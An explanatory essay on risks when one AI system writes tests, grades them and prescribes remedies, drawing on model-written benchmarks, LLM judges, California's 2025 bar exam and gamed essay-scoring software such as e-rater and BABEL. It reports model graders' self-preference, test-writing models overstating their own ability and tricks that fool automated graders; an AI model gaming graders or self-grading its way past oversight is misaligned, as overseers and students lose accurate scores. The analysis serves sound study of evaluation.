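# Risks of one AI system writing the test, grading it and prescribing the remedy

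## What it means for one system to test, grade and prescribe

In a closed assessment loop, one system sets the target, writes the test, grades it and recommends the remedy, with no outside measure. Teachers have long done all these jobs in their own classrooms, but their students also sit exams that other people write and mark. Software can now do the same jobs for many schools at once, and AI developers use language models in much the same way to test and retrain other models. In both settings, it is hard to see how anyone would find out that the scores were wrong.

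In an imaginary ninth-grade class of 30 students, an AI writing tutor sets the target for the term, which is to support claims with evidence. It writes an essay prompt about school uniforms, scores the essays from 1 to 4, and gives 12 students a low mark for evidence. It then gives those students exercises on quoting sources. Two weeks later it writes a new prompt and scores the new essays. Only the system has read any of the essays when it reports to the teacher that the class average for evidence has risen from 2.3 to 3.0.

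Existing products do large parts of this. Newsela, an American education company, offers a writing product whose AI generates the prompts and gives feedback on the essays. Tutor AI, which Edwards (2026) describes in *What is Tutor AI and How Can I Use It To Teach?*, builds personalized courses and their assessments. ESC7's *WriteAlign ECR Grader*, from a regional education service in Texas, scores essays, suggests teaching strategies and student groups, and reports progress towards the state's tests. The Texas tool does not control the whole process, because the state wrote the scoring criteria and runs the exam at the end.

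The same arrangement occurs in AI development. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that admits when it does not know something. A language model writes a benchmark (a set of tasks for measuring and comparing models) of 500 questions and grades the assistant's answers. The model finds that the assistant guesses at medical doses instead of admitting it does not know them, and writes several thousand training examples to correct this. After training, the same model writes new questions and grades the assistant again.

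Researchers have built most of the parts of a system that tests, grades and prescribes. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has an AI agent do the work of a data team. The agent reads the transcripts of a model's attempts at a benchmark, writes new tasks aimed at where the model failed, and checks their difficulty and quality. *AutoDataBench* scores the new tasks and stops before any training. In *Autodata* (2026), one agent directs a question writer, a weak and a strong solver, and a judge, and looks for questions that the strong solver can answer and the weak one mostly cannot. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the complete system. Its central agent writes the rules for judging other agents, sends a sample to a second model for audit, rewrites the rules when the audit fails, and proposes fixes for frequent defects.

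### The four jobs

Both imaginary cases contain four jobs, and each job supplies the material for the next.

| Job | Writing tutor | Model testing an assistant | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the target and writing the test | Chooses "use of evidence"; writes the prompt and scoring levels | Chooses "admits ignorance"; writes 500 questions | Questions and scoring rules |
| Grading | Scores 30 essays | Scores the answers | Scores by student or by topic |
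| Prescribing | Assigns exercises on quoting | Writes training examples about doses | Exercises or training data |
| Checking whether the remedy worked | Sets and scores a second essay | Asks and grades new questions | A gain or a loss, which shapes the next target |

Information is lost during this process. The scoring rules cover only the parts of good writing that the system included in its target. A mark of 2 out of 4 for evidence does not show why the student got it, so a student who misread the prompt may receive the same exercises as one who had no evidence to offer. The final check uses the original target, so it measures improvement only in "evidence" as the system first defined it. In ordinary schooling, an exam board, a marker, a teacher and a later employer might share these jobs, and each would bring a somewhat different idea of good writing.

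### The vocabulary of measurement

A *construct* is the quality that a test is meant to measure. For the tutor it is skill in writing, and for the assistant it is honesty about what it does not know. An *item* is a single question or task. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria and levels for scoring answers. In *iRULER* (2026), a research system for revising essays, a language model uses the rubric's level descriptions to score each criterion, and the software combines the scores into a weighted total between 0 and 100. A language model that scores answers is called a *model grader*, or LLM judge. Some model graders score their own output higher than its quality warrants, a tendency that researchers call self-preference.

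*Reliability* is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the test or the grading. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. Samuel Messick's 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined several older notions of validity into one concept and argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The tutor's marks might therefore be good enough for choosing next week's exercise but unfit for deciding who repeats the year.

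Messick named two major threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The tutor would have this problem if it scored only single drafts, because planning and revising are a large part of writing well. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something outside the construct affects the scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly hard reading passages, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Scores can also be too high, as when some students already know the passage in a reading test. Messick thought both threats were at work in every assessment, and that people would disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, communication skill might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the construct in a broader test of mathematical ability.

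Testing organizations guard against both threats with documentation and data. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the American testing organization ETS, calls for documents linking both the task and the rubric to the construct. It also calls for comparing the machine's scores with human ratings, at the start and then continuously. A single AI system running the whole process could produce the documents, since a language model can easily write a page on how its rubric reflects good writing, but people would have to supply the ratings.

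Those ratings are an example of an *external anchor*, a measurement that does not come from the system under examination. Real candidates' answers and later outcomes are other examples. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes an experiment in a chain of private schools in Turkey where the external anchor was a set of standardized exams administered by outsiders. Researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant, which they used over ten weeks, mostly to generate lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students of the teachers who had been weaker beforehand. The comparison is loose because the other teachers could use any AI tools they liked. Still, marks on the teachers' own exams would have been a poor way to detect the fall, because the tool under study had generated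 some of those exams.

An anchor can also be partial. The rubric in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) was developed through use on some of the same AI models it later tested, and the paper warns that it may have come to detect whatever differences those models happen to have. The paper considers the rubric's results on 74 real human conversations from outside that process reassuring, but it calls the problem "mitigated but not eliminated" and proposes a pilot with human scorers.

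### What happens to a score under pressure

The problems so far have come from a badly chosen measure. Two well-known laws describe how a good measure can also become a bad one once people act on it.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more it exposes the indicator to "corruption pressures" and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples is a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to uncover this. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, and on that definition they had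 succeeded.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In a later account, which a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more briefly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

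Neither law quantifies the effect. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) do so for a simple case in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. A statistician fits a scoring formula to honest data and publishes it, and people then alter their own data to score higher. Suppose the formula gives a feature a weight of β, and altering that feature by an amount *a* takes effort equivalent to *ca*²/2 points of score. A person does best by altering it by β/*c*, which makes the score too high by β²/*c*. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore quadruples the resulting error. If the tutor's formula gives a large weight to quotations, students have good reason to add them. The model assumes that the alterations don't change what the score is meant to measure, but a student who practises for an essay test may well learn to write better. No one can tell from the score alone how much of a gain is learning and how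 much is padding.

Goodhart also points out that authorities that set a target often want to show they met it, and may adjust their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to claim success. A company whose tutor reports its own results is in a similar position.

Accountants deal with this problem by separating duties. In a well-run office, the clerk who approves a payment does not also send the money, enter it in the ledger and reconcile the ledger with the bank statement. A clerk with all of those jobs could pay an invented supplier and call it rent, and the books would still balance. An honest clerk's misreading of an invoice would be nearly as hard to catch, because the clerk would rely on the same misreading when checking the work. Auditors call this a self-review threat, and their professional rules restrict firms from auditing accounts they prepared. The bank statement matters as much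 as the second person because the clerk did not write it. Separation works best when the two parties make different mistakes. Language models often make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors), so a second model may add less than a second clerk would.

### Why people build closed loops anyway

These systems mostly save time. Robertson, in *Introducing Khan Academy's New Academic Essay Feedback Tool*, imagines a teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 100 two-page essays, or nearly 17 hours on one round of drafts. According to Khan Academy's *AI writing tools for the classroom now free for teachers*, its Writing Coach comments within seconds and accepts revised drafts for more feedback, which few teachers could offer a full class.

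The savings are similar when the test-taker is a model. The evaluation in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* covered 19 agents, took about two to seven minutes per agent, and needed no human work on individual items. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), on tests for robots and simulated bodies, identifies two recurring tasks that a loop takes over: detecting when a test has become too easy for models, and updating it so that it stays difficult. Someone then has to manage a test that keeps changing, and it becomes harder to compare scores from one month to the next.

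Older essay-scoring software needed specialists to design measures of features such as grammar and development, and to combine them to predict human ratings. As Casabianca and colleagues explain, a developer can now simply prompt a language model with the rubric and the essay. This takes far less effort, partly because it skips the step of fitting scores to human ratings. But unless someone tunes the model on such ratings, nothing explicitly connects its scores to human judgment.

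A better reason than cost for using one system is that it can test exactly what was taught or what went wrong. A state exam covers a year or more of work, so it is little use for finding out whether students understood Tuesday's lesson on quoting sources. A system that planned the lesson can write a question about it and respond to the answers the same day. Likewise, a general benchmark may include few questions about the doses for which the assistant gives confident but unfounded answers, while a model that has read the transcripts can write a hundred questions about those doses.

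### Agreement without accuracy

That close fit between teaching and testing can also let the loop go wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the tutor equates evidence with quotations. Its prompts invite quotations, its rubric rewards them and its exercises drill them. The second essays contain more of them, and the average score rises from 2.3 to 3.0. Regrading the essays produces the same marks. The test, grades and exercises are all consistent with one another, but the students may argue no better than before.

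Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, tested how far such agreement can be trusted. Their system writes English test items for American schools, sends them to a commercial model for grading, and extracts correction rules for later items from the grader's feedback. In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 items passed. The grader was also consistent. Among 2,778 items it scored more than once, its verdict changed for 2.6% to 6.6%, depending on the format. The researchers then gave 390 items to three models from other companies without showing them the verdicts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was about 0.13 after adjusting for how rarely items fail in normal production.

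The three outside models' disagreement with the commercial grader makes its 97.8% pass rate and steady verdicts weak evidence of good items, even though the grader is a different model from the writers. The disagreement does not prove the grader wrong, because the outside models agreed with each other no better than they agreed with it.

The disagreement was greatest on fill-in-the-blank items. Of those the commercial grader had passed, two of the outside models both rejected 9.9%, compared with 1.0% of the multiple-choice items. The main reason they gave was that the answer key left out acceptable answers. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that multiple-choice items are easier to grade because the model writes the options along with the question, so the grader mainly has to check that the item is consistent with itself. The key to a blank has to match what English allows, which the model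 does not control. A student who wrote a correct word that was missing from the key would lose the mark, and a tutor might then assign exercises for a weakness the student does not have. The study includes no student answers, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

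## How a model that writes the test shapes what is measured

A careful reader can spot the incomplete answer keys that Chen and colleagues found, because they are faults in finished questions, but can't inspect a question that the model never wrote. A model that writes its own tests chooses a target, drafts questions, filters them, estimates their difficulty and releases them. At each step, part of what the test is meant to measure can drop out while every remaining question still looks reasonable.

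### From target to released question

The writing tutor equated evidence with quotations. Supporting a claim also means judging whether a source is trustworthy and dropping a claim that has no support, but these skills are hard to see in a short essay. Human examiners make similar compromises, but exam boards usually publish an outline of the topics and the number of questions on each, so teachers can see what is missing and complain.

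A model that drafts test questions may copy the form of good ones without testing what they test. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) gave eleven open models a few items from a benchmark of commonsense reasoning about cause and effect, and had each model write about 1,000 more. Every item has a short premise and two possible causes or results. In one original item, a girl receives a trophy, and the test-taker has to decide whether she won a spelling bee or made a new friend. People judged 300 items from each model, and an item counted as valid if they all preferred the answer the model had intended. The share of valid items ranged from 10% for the weakest model to 46% for the best. Those models are long out of date, and current ones would almost certainly do much better, but the ways the items failed are still instructive.

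The wrong answer is the hard part of such an item to write, because it should be related to the premise without being a likely cause or result of it. One model wrote an item about why a woman was arrested, and the choices were that she stole something or that she was a zombie. The raters agreed on the answer, so the item was valid, but a test-taker can reject the zombie without thinking about causes. A writer of the original benchmark judged only 45% to 66% of each model's valid items good enough to add to it. The valid items were also easier than the human-written benchmark, with ten of the eleven models scoring 1 to 11 percentage points higher on them.

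Filtering removes many bad drafts, but a simple filter can also remove good ones. Suppose a model answers its own draft questions and discards those where its answer differs from the answer key it wrote. If it drafts 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and matches its key on 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, the filter keeps 76 easy questions and 10 hard ones. The share of hard questions falls from 20% to under 12%. Some of the discarded questions had correct keys, but the model got them wrong the second time. If the model makes the same error both times, the question stays in the test with a wrong key.

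In this way a model can unintentionally avoid questions it handles badly. It may also write fewer usable questions on its weak topics. Roemmele and Gordon found that models that did better on the original benchmark also wrote more valid items (a rank correlation of 0.87). They compared different models, so it is a guess, though a likely one, that a single model writes worse questions on its weak topics. Their best model chose its own intended answer 86% of the time, although people accepted only 46% of its items. A test filtered this way will therefore tend to overstate the ability of the model that wrote it, which is one possible source of the self-bias that researchers measure in model-written benchmarks.

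Test developers normally estimate difficulty by giving draft questions to people like those who will sit the test. Simulated test-takers are cheaper, but they can underrepresent people at the bottom of the scale. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had a language model answer 14 questions on digital skills as 1,300 different people. The model used the lowest category in 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, compared with 13.7% to 21.5% for real adults. WestEd (2026), an American education research organization, warns that model-based estimates make questions look too easy, especially hard open-ended ones. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) states that scoring draft questions with its own simulated survey respondents cannot establish validity, and that screening questions still requires an independent study with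 people.

A traditional exam board can try out new questions by including them unscored in a live exam before it uses them for marks. An AI tutor that writes an essay prompt on Monday and grades the essays on Friday has no such trial, so its students' marks count even though the prompt is untested.

### Questions that resemble one another

A model asked for 500 questions may return the same few ideas in many settings. Khan Academy's tool for generating practice answers already guards against similar repetition by flagging pairs that are more than 85% similar in meaning, and mathematical answers that differ only in their numbers. In a test, repetition can make a large set of questions seem to cover more than it does. If most of the questions about admitting ignorance concern drug doses, an assistant could learn to be cautious about doses and go on inventing court cases.

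The usual statistics can make such a test look better. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, rises when a test's questions correlate more strongly with one another. Its standardized form equals *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) for *n* questions with an average correlation of *r*. Ten varied questions with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.71. Ten similar questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give 0.91, although they may cover much less of the construct. Song and Hong's simulated adults produced an alpha of about 0.94 while almost never using the bottom of the scale.

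### Revising until the grader agrees

The grader can also shape the test, because developers want questions that it can score. In Khan Academy's Explain Your Thinking activity, for example, a student solves a mathematics problem and then explains the solution to an AI over as many as four turns. A model grader checks which criteria the student has met, and the system asks about the rest. Khan Academy's paper *Pre-Pilot Optimization of Conversation-Based Assessment Items Using Synthetic Response Data* (Burleigh, Chen and DiCerbo, 2025) describes a tool for improving the criteria before they are used with real students. Item writers draft the criteria, assemble 150 invented student answers with a model's help, label each answer themselves and run the grader. If the grader's results don't match their labels well enough, they rewrite the criteria and try again. The target was 0.80 on the Matthews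 correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that can be read like Cohen's kappa.

Six authors developed 17 items over 68 of these cycles. At first the grader could score 59% of the items reliably, and by the end it could score all of them. The final figure is unsurprising, because the authors kept revising each item until it met the target. Four of the 17 items still missed another target, that the grader pass no more than 10% of wrong answers.

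The authors revised the definition of a correct answer. In one item, students calculate how many rides they can buy with a fixed number of credits, get a decimal and round it down. Under the original criteria, the grader checked whether the student recognized that the number of rides must be whole and that rounding up would exceed the budget. The grader gave credit for implied reasoning, but the authors did not when they labeled the responses, and agreement was only 0.554. In the final criteria, the authors instructed the grader to reject implied reasoning, and agreement rose to 0.971.

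A student might write, "It comes to 6.7, so 6 rides, because 7 would cost too much." This student seems to understand the problem, but the answer fails the final criteria because it never states that 0.7 of a ride makes no sense. The item now partly measures willingness to state the obvious, which could disadvantage students who write in a second language or who think the point doesn't need stating.

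The follow-up questions should let some of these students show that they understand. DiCerbo reports in *Exploring How to Improve Assessment with AI* that 20.0% of students on an algebra item and 36.1% on a geometry item showed understanding by the end of the conversation but not at the start. The stricter rule may also be what the researchers wanted, since they wrote the labels. In a fully closed loop, the model would write the labels too, and the criteria could shift towards whatever the grader marks most consistently.

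Revising criteria in this way is most likely to remove credit for answers that nobody anticipated. Burleigh and colleagues acknowledge that real students use unexpected terms, analogies and kinds of error that invented answers miss, and that criteria tuned to one model, GPT-4o, may not suit another. Khan Academy sensibly treats the tool as preparation for trials with students. Without the revisions, seven of the items would have been abandoned or put through costly pilots, and abandoning them might have narrowed the test more than rewriting their criteria did.

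People who grade answers change their criteria too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who build software with language models as they used a tool that proposes criteria and writes automatic checks for each one. Most of them worked on a task in which a model extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they often discovered their criteria by grading. The paper calls this "criteria drift".

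Sometimes participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, which is a good reason to change a rubric, but sometimes they reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model was doing. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. That could be a sensible correction or a lowered standard, and only someone who knows what the output is for can tell which. The study was small and its sessions were short, but it shows a difficulty for any closed loop. If a model fixes its rubric in advance, it will miss the criteria that people discover by grading, but if it revises the rubric afterwards, it may excuse the faults it has just seen.

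### The California bar exam

About 4,200 people sat California's bar exam in February 2025. The firm responsible for analysing how well the questions worked had used ChatGPT to draft 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions. The fullest account is the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam*, published in July 2026.

The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, wanted to let candidates take it remotely, mainly to save money. Its usual supplier of questions, the National Conference of Bar Examiners, doesn't normally allow this, so the State Bar hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new ones. They signed the contract in August 2024, six months before the exam, whereas the National Conference may spend up to three years on a question. Kaplan's contract did not specify the topics within each subject, and for three subjects the State Bar planned to reuse questions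 from its exam for first-year law students. In October, staff realized that these questions left out much of criminal procedure, including searches, confessions and the exclusion of evidence. The State Bar used AI to fill this gap in what the exam was meant to measure, which people had created through poor planning.

State Bar staff assumed that Kaplan had no time to help and turned to ACS Ventures, the Bar's consultants on the statistics of testing. According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS edited ChatGPT's drafts for structure but did not check them for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Those checks fell to review panels, which ACS also designed and led. After the exam, ACS analysed the results and advised which questions should count. Staff did not tell the Bar's executive director or board about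 the AI questions. The ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers* reported that the state's Supreme Court had not known either and demanded an explanation.

The California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares the three sources of questions. The last row below comes from the State Bar's filing.

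| | AI questions (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Not scored, for any reason | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Not scored because of negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |

A performance issue could mean that a question was too easy or too hard, that candidates ignored most of the wrong answers, or that the question had low *discrimination*, which is how closely success on it goes with success on the whole exam. When discrimination is negative, weaker candidates get the question right more often than stronger ones. On one AI question about criminal law, 34% of candidates chose the official answer and 50% chose another, and the discrimination was −0.15. That question probably had a flaw in its wording or answer key. But a question with an issue can still be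 a good one. Nearly everyone may get it right because every new lawyer ought to know the answer, and the State Bar counted 19 of the 40 questions with issues toward candidates' scores.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, even with only 29 AI questions. A standard 95% interval around the AI figure runs from about 28% to 62%, well above the rate for the other sources. Subject matter is a bigger complication. The California State Auditor's *Sources of February 2025 Bar Exam Questions, Issues, and Removals From Scoring* (2026) lists 14 of the AI questions under criminal law and procedure, including 8 of the 13 with issues. Only 1 of the other 15 questions in that subject had an issue, so the subject as a whole does not explain the high rate. But many of the AI questions covered the missing topics, which may have been harder to write about. In the other subjects, 5 of 15 AI questions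 had issues, compared with 26 of 156 from the other sources, but the AI numbers are too small to settle the matter. The auditor also could not determine how reliable the State Bar's records were, though it judged the evidence as a whole sufficient for its findings.

The AI questions were also rushed, which makes the comparison even harder. Staff asked for most of them at the end of October and finalized the exam on January 10. Kaplan's lawyers wrote and edited their questions over several rounds, while statisticians produced the AI questions with a chatbot. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well AI could write legal questions with time and expert help. In a trial that November, 11 of the 14 AI questions did well enough to go into the real exam. The auditor did not think that using AI was wrong in itself.

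The State Bar of California defended the questions by saying that panels of lawyers and law teachers had reviewed all of them without knowing who wrote them, and that a subject expert had checked them for legal accuracy. It also said that the scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above its target of 0.80. Reliability was 0.87 before the State Bar dropped the 29 unscored questions. Only 23 of the 171 scored questions were AI questions, so the overall reliability is weak evidence about them.

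The reviews did take place, but they were weaker than this defence suggests. One expert covered all seven subjects, whereas the National Conference uses 14 people, and his main review left out 23 questions. Twelve days before the exam, he looked at all 200 questions and found six that might be legally wrong, but the State Bar had already printed and uploaded the questions. None of those six was an AI question. The panels had found no problem with 12 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later left unscored. Expert reading can catch legal errors, but it seems to have been much worse at predicting which questions would mislead well-prepared candidates.

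Many candidates complained of typing errors and strange wording, according to the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025), and statistics on their answers later supported the complaints. Trying out all 200 questions could have revealed the same faults before they affected anyone, but the State Bar had time to try out only 35.

Martin Pritikin, a law school dean quoted by the ABA Journal, saw an obvious incentive for ACS to "paint a rosy picture" of an exam it had helped write. The auditor described a risk of perceived conflicts of interest and recommended separating the roles, and the State Bar accepted that recommendation. Yet ACS's analysis found issues in nearly half of its own questions. The analysis used answers from thousands of test takers, who had no stake in making the questions look good.

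## What automated graders reward

Every multiple-choice question in the California bar exam had an official answer, so marking it took no judgment. Essays have no official answer, so software that grades them must measure some feature of the text that usually accompanies good writing. Such software has existed for about sixty years, so there is a long record of what it measures and what happens when writers find out.

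### From word counts to rubrics

Ellis Page developed the first automated essay grader in the 1960s. In a 1966 article quoted in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Page distinguished a *trin*, the quality a teacher cares about, from a *prox*, a measurable stand-in for it. His example was diction. Computers could not measure how aptly a writer chose words, but they could count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common words. Students with better diction probably use rarer words, so the count could serve as a *prox* for diction.

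A developer also has to decide how much each prox should count. Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006) explains that the usual method was to have people score a few hundred essays on one prompt, then use statistics to find the combination of proxes that best predicted their scores. Suppose the formula starts at 1 and adds 0.006 for every word and 0.05 for every percentage point of rare words. An essay of 300 words with 10% rare words gets 3.3. A student who pastes in another 200 words with the same share of rare words gets 4.5, even if the addition is irrelevant to the prompt.

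ETS has used a grader of this type, e-rater, since 1999. The first version drew on more than 60 features, and which ones counted varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Attali and Burstein, who worked at ETS, replaced them with a small set that teachers would recognize. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The software finds grammatical errors partly by looking for pairs of neighbouring words that seldom occur together in edited English. A feature for organization compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan of an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion, and a fourth main point adds nothing to the score. Another feature, for development, measures the average length of these parts. The remaining features measure how rare and how long the words are, and how well the vocabulary suits the prompt.

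With a language model, a developer can supply the rubric and the essay and ask for a mark. The developer no longer has to choose the proxies, but nobody can read off their weights. A language model can follow an argument, which e-rater could not. Researchers have to test it to find out whether its marks also rise with length and unusual words.

### Agreement with human markers

Developers usually defend a grader by showing that its scores agree with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of essays on which the two scores are identical, or within one point of each other. This can flatter a grader, because two markers who only ever give 2 or 3 will never be more than a point apart. Researchers therefore prefer *quadratic weighted kappa*, which allows for chance agreement and penalizes large differences much more than small ones. For a scale with *k* levels, the formula is

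κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)².

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays that the person scored *i* and the software scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share that would get those two scores if someone shuffled the software's scores at random. Since (*k* − 1)² cancels out, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two scores to the average expected after shuffling. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

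Suppose a person and two imaginary graders score the same ten essays from 1 to 4.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious grader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Erratic grader | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The cautious grader is one point out on four essays, so its average squared difference is 0.4. Shuffling the marks would raise this to 1.3, which gives a kappa of 0.69. The erratic grader matches the person on nine essays but gives a 4 to an essay the person gave a 1. That error makes its average squared difference 0.9, compared with 2.1 after shuffling, so its kappa is only 0.57. Yet the cautious grader never gives the lowest or highest mark, so a teacher could not use it to pick out the weakest or strongest students.

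Kappa is also a poor guide to how accurately a grader scores essays written to suit it, because developers normally calculate kappa on essays by students who were not trying to do that. Suppose the cautious grader scores 1,000 ordinary essays in the same proportions as above, plus ten by students who have found a trick that earns a 3 for an essay worth 1. Kappa falls from 0.69 to 0.67, a drop small enough to go unnoticed. If a test-preparation company then taught the trick to half the candidates, the grader would become far less accurate, but its published kappa would still be 0.69.

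Attali and Burstein noted a weakness in this kind of evidence. They pointed out that software measuring only length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, but would clearly not be a valid test of writing. Length probably works as a measure because students with more to say write more, but it stops working when students pad their essays. Perelman compares such measures to a wall of books, which usually indicates that the owner reads, though a decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

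### Essays written to fool e-rater

In an early ETS test of e-rater, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001, *Stumping E-Rater*) asked specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. This was a hard test because the specialists had professional knowledge that few candidates have.

The National Council of Teachers of English summarized the results in a position statement against machine scoring, NCTE (2013). Human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%. Burstein and Chodorow had found average agreement of about 92% on ordinary essays, both between two readers and between e-rater and a reader. The two studies used different essays and may have counted agreement differently, but the tricks seem to have reduced e-rater's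 agreement with the readers without reducing the readers' agreement with each other.

Some of the successful essays repeated whole paragraphs. Others borrowed key phrases from the question and simply agreed with its claim, although the task was to analyse it. Several of these essays got e-rater's top score of 6 but very low scores from human readers. E-rater less often scored essays too low, but writers could lose marks by using subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

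Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail as the only marker in an important exam. ETS later added flags for repetition that send an essay straight to human raters, according to a 2014 chapter by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, also called *Stumping e-rater*. The GMAT, a business school test, already paired e-rater with a human rater for every essay. A human rater can catch tricks that nobody anticipated when designing the flags.

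In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program to show how little an essay needed to score well on e-rater. Their Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, takes one to three keywords and produces a nonsense essay. One essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." They wrote the program in only four weekly meetings, and its essays earned high scores from all four grading engines they could access. Pearson, which sold a fifth, had earlier refused Perelman access.

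Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an ETS practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for graduate school admission. E-rater gave every essay at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords.

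ETS responded with a way to flag BABEL essays, which its researchers described in 2018. Perelman calls this a solution to a problem that does not exist, since no candidate could run BABEL during an exam. But candidates can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, and Perelman says test-preparation companies already teach students to exploit e-rater's flaws. The new version of e-rater also still gave the flagged essays respectable scores. They got 3s and 4s on two tasks like those in the GRE, and nearly all got 5s on what was probably a task from the English-language test TOEFL.

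BABEL showed that e-rater did not check whether an essay made sense, but it is weaker evidence of how many marks a real student could gain. When researchers in another ETS experiment replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer, rarer ones, scores rose only modestly.

### The vendors' trials of 2012

The companies answered such criticism by saying that their engines matched human markers on real students' work. In a trial linked to a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, nine testing companies scored responses from state exams. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner analysed the results and concluded that software could produce scores similar to human ones. In a press release, a university called the two "virtually identical" in accuracy.

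Perelman (2024) disputes that conclusion in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, noting that half of the eight sets of responses came with rubrics that scored understanding of a text rather than writing. In five sets, the average response had fewer than 175 words. The paragraph breaks were also missing, so no engine could judge how well a student had organized paragraphs.

His most damaging objection is that Shermis and Hamner measured the human readers' reliability by comparing one reader with another, but measured the software against an official final score. In four of the sets, that official score was the higher of the two readers' scores. If the readers gave a response 3 and 4, they had disagreed, but software that predicted 4 was exactly right. A company could teach its software to round up by training it on official scores, whereas the readers had no such guidance. In those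 four sets, the readers' average was 0.12 to 0.18 points below the official average.

This objection removes much of the support for the claim that software equalled people, but it does not prove that people were better, and Perelman calls the evidence for that inconclusive. Human readers did better on some of the measures he examined, but the results for weighted kappa were mixed. Weighted kappa also tends to rise with the number of levels in the scale, so comparing a set scored from 0 to 3 with one scored from 0 to 30 is risky. The students also had little reason to write for a machine, because human readers had marked the original exams. Even a fair trial on these responses would therefore have left the problem of trick essays unresolved.

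### Errors that differ between groups

A good average can also hide errors in scoring particular groups of writers. In 2012, ETS researchers found that e-rater scored one type of GRE essay by candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The effect size (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of scores) was 0.60. E-rater scored African American candidates, especially men, lower than human raters did.

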